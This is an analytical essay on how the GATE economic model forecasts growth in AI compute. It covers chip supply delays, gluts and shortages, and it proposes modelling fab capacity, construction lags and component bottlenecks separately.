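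The leading AI developers can also take computing power from other users of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, faster than the world's. If the two companies start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples, they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

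Once the leading companies can no longer increase their share of the world's AI computing power, they can grow only as fast as the total. For them to keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even with chips improving. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that means more than $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. A model that tracks only the total stock would not show the slowdown at the leading companies, which train the most capable systems.

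Prices suggest the cheap period was already ending in 2026. The hourly cost of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% that year, according to Epoch AI, although chips had historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year.

### Two builders who both get it wrong

Suppose demand for chips starts at 100, grows by 50% a year for three years and then stops growing. New capacity takes two years to arrive. One group of builders orders enough to match current demand. Another assumes this growth will continue and orders enough to meet the demand it expects in two years.

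| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 100 | 150 | 225 | 337.5 | 337.5 | 337.5 |
| Capacity if builders match today's demand | 100 | 100 | 100 | 150 | 225 | 337.5 |
| Capacity if builders extrapolate growth | 100 | 100 | 225 | 337.5 | 506 | 759 |

The cautious builders can meet only 44% of demand in year 3, and they catch up two years after growth has ended. The other builders meet demand exactly in year 3, but they also place their largest order that year, and by year 5 they have 2.25 times the capacity they need. Builders who expect half as much growth as this second group, on a logarithmic scale, meet 67% of demand in year 3 and have 1.5 times the capacity they need in year 5.

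A rising-cost rule alone produces neither the shortage nor the glut. With the default settings in *GATE* and no wear, builders would pay 3.75 times the normal cost and meet demand every year. When demand stopped growing, they would stop buying, and nothing would be left idle.

The extrapolators overbuild by the growth they expected during the delay before new capacity arrives. They would end up with 1.5 times the capacity they needed if the delay were one year, and 3.4 times if it were three. A model without a delay therefore leaves out the main reason fast growth is risky.

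No historical glut was as bad as the extrapolators' glut. The largest excess after the seven peaks in American chip production described earlier was 34%. Real firms have usually been more cautious than the extrapolators, and total demand for chips rarely grows by 50% for three years in a row.

Other customers also limit the damage when fabs overestimate AI demand, but less so as AI's share of production grows. If AI takes 12 of every 100 wafers and fabs plan for its demand to double twice, they will build capacity for 136 wafers. If AI's demand stays flat, they will have 36% more capacity than they need. If AI starts with 28 wafers, the same mistake leaves them with 84% more than they need. Both cases assume other demand stays the same.

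Leaving out the delay causes a much smaller error for packaging than for logic and memory, because TSMC could add packaging tools to existing buildings in under a year. Finished chips also take time to go into operation, and when the stock of chips triples every year, even a delay of a few months leaves a large part of it unused. Epoch AI calculates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if chips take one quarter to go into operation, and about 12 million if they take two. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by late that year it could install them within weeks.

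### Foresight hides the cost of fast growth

A planner with perfect foresight would have ordered packaging lines before ChatGPT and memory fabs during the slump of 2023. Real companies did neither.

The planner's foresight also makes it spend far too much. In the default run, it spends nearly $20 trillion a year. If all of that went on chips, and the stock started at the roughly 6.7 million H100-equivalents that sales estimates imply for the end of 2024, the planner would add about 14 million in a year. Buyers actually added 13 million in 2025 for less than a twentieth of the money.

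So two large errors in the model roughly cancel out. The planner is willing to spend too much, and the adjustment cost wastes most of what it spends, so the growth in computing power can look reasonable even though the spending doesn't. Correcting only the cost rule would make the results worse, because a planner that knows AI will succeed would buy even more chips if they were cheaper. Modellers need to correct the planner's foresight at the same time.

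### When a smooth rule is good enough

Gaps of this size may matter little in a forecast that covers several decades. In *GATE*, the share of tasks that AI can do rises with the logarithm of the computing power used to train it. Under the default settings, that computing power grows by a factor of almost a million as AI goes from automating 10% of tasks to all of them. Having 2.25 times too much or too little computing power changes the share by only about 5 percentage points. The paper uses a similar argument to treat training as continuous rather than as separate runs. When computing power grows exponentially, the latest additions make up most of the total, so their exact timing hardly matters.

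Gluts also leave behind capacity that can meet later demand. In the two-builder example, the extra capacity would be fully used within two years if demand began growing by 50% a year again.

Even a very simple rule has done well so far, though partly by luck. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario of rapid AI progress, assumed that the stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, with chip production rising 1.65-fold and chip efficiency 1.35-fold. Starting from 10 million H100-equivalents, that gives 22.5 million at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million. The forecast started about 50% above Epoch's figure but then assumed slower growth than actually occurred, so the two errors partly offset each other.

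Simple rules are also easier to check, since anyone can see the two growth rates and ask whether they are right. The outside reviewer whose comments Epoch AI published argued that such models have to "start somewhere", and that an equation gives people something definite to disagree with.

The claim that shortages and gluts cancel out is less convincing. Suppose demand is 100 every year, and capacity is 50 in one year and 150 in the next. Capacity averages 100, but output averages only 75, because it is limited to 50 by capacity in the first year and to 100 by demand in the second. Lower prices during the glut would win back some of the lost sales, though probably not all. Errors in both directions therefore reduce the amount of computing power in use.

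A shortage can also affect output more than it affects the share of tasks that are automated. In the model, each running copy of an AI system is a "digital worker". If AI companies have only 44% of the computing power they planned for running AI, they can run only 44% as many copies, so the same systems do less than half as much work.

Smooth rules cause the largest errors if AI transforms the economy quickly. The default simulation begins in 2025 and has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027. A chipmaker that decided at the start of 2025 to build a fab in Taiwan would sell its first chips around April 2027, and one in the United States would do so in late 2028. The early boom would therefore have to rely almost entirely on chips from fabs that were already open or under construction when the simulation started. However much a planner was willing to pay, it could get more chips only by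 taking wafers from other customers. AI might eventually shorten construction, but it would first have to become capable enough using the chips that existing fabs can make.

The second danger is that companies lose access to finance. Epoch AI reports that capital spending takes up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies leading the expansion. Suppose a company earns $100 billion, borrows $50 billion and invests all $150 billion. If its profits fall by 20% and lenders refuse to lend more, it can invest only $80 billion, 47% less than before. The model has no lenders, and the planner can use any part of world output that it does not need for something else.

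Existing chips would remain after such a bust. But chipmakers that lost orders would cut their own investment, as they did in 2023, and could be short of capacity again when demand next rose.

### How to repair the rule

The most useful change would be to track fabs separately from the chips they make. In a simple version, with Q for the compute stock and F for the number of wafers fabs can process in a year:

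Q(t+1) = 0.7 × Q(t) + e(t) × s(t) × u(t) × F(t)

F(t+2) = (1 − d) × F(t+1) + n(t), where n(t) cannot be less than zero

Here e is the computing power made from each wafer, s is AI's share of wafers, u is utilisation and d is the share of fab capacity that closes each year. Companies order new capacity n in year t, and it becomes available two years later.

This separates things that the equation in *GATE* combines. A better chip raises e without straining fabs, and replacing worn-out chips costs no more than usual if the fabs already exist. Reallocation raises s, which can't exceed 100%. Companies can stop ordering new capacity, but they can't get back what they spent on old capacity, so a mistaken order leads to idle fabs or low prices. The model would also need a price at which owners stop running a fab.

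The models also need investors whose forecasts can be wrong. A single number could set how builders forecast demand, from zero for those who match today's demand to one for those who expect recent growth to continue. *GATE* already includes wrong beliefs in its add-on for research benefits. The planner plans the whole simulation using wrong beliefs about research, and the program then calculates what happens when it follows that plan in the model's actual economy. The same method could give the planner wrong beliefs about future demand for AI. But in that add-on the planner never learns from its mistakes. Letting it make a new plan each year would be more realistic, but Epoch AI has not done this because it would take much more computation.

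A single fab variable would still miss the bottlenecks. Suppose there is enough logic capacity for 10 million accelerators, enough HBM for 7 million and enough packaging for 6 million. The industry can make 6 million. Doubling packaging raises that to only 7 million, because HBM then runs out. The model should set output to the smallest of the three limits and give each limit its own delay.

Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, memory rose from 52% to 63% of the four large designers' spending on components, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%, according to Epoch AI. That fits a bottleneck moving from packaging to memory, although newer accelerators also carry more memory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates how much of each component the leading designers used in each quarter of that period, so modellers could use it to set the limits.

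| Repair | Data that could set it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fab capacity as its own variable | SEMI's fab database and Epoch AI's wafer estimates | Reliable public figures for world capacity since 2011 |
| Construction delay | VerWey's record of 635 fabs, plus separate delays for packaging and empty cleanrooms | Dates on which companies decided to build |
| Investment that firms cannot reverse | Resale prices of fabs and tools, and the prices at which makers idle lines | Enough sales, since few fabs change hands |
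| Forecasts that can be wrong | Old forecasts from companies, SEMI and TrendForce, compared with what happened | Enough cycles to separate bad luck from bad judgement |
| Separate limits for wafers, packaging and memory | Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for each component | Data from a bust, since both years were part of a boom |

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* could help modellers study the delay between selling chips and running them. It covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, and modellers could compare what those sites have installed with what chipmakers had sold.

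The model would remain a manageable size after the repairs. It currently solves for five numbers in each of 160 years, or 800 in total. Adding separate investment in logic, memory and packaging would raise that to 1,280. Wrong forecasts and several competing investors would be much harder to add, because the program would have to solve each investor's problem and work out how their plans affect one another.

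Including competing investors would also give the model prices, which researchers could use to test it early. The *GATE* paper gives this as one reason for its suggestion of a version with markets as future work. Chip prices would be especially useful. If a model had predicted the growth in computing power correctly but had prices rising tenfold in 2025, researchers would have seen the mistake within a year.
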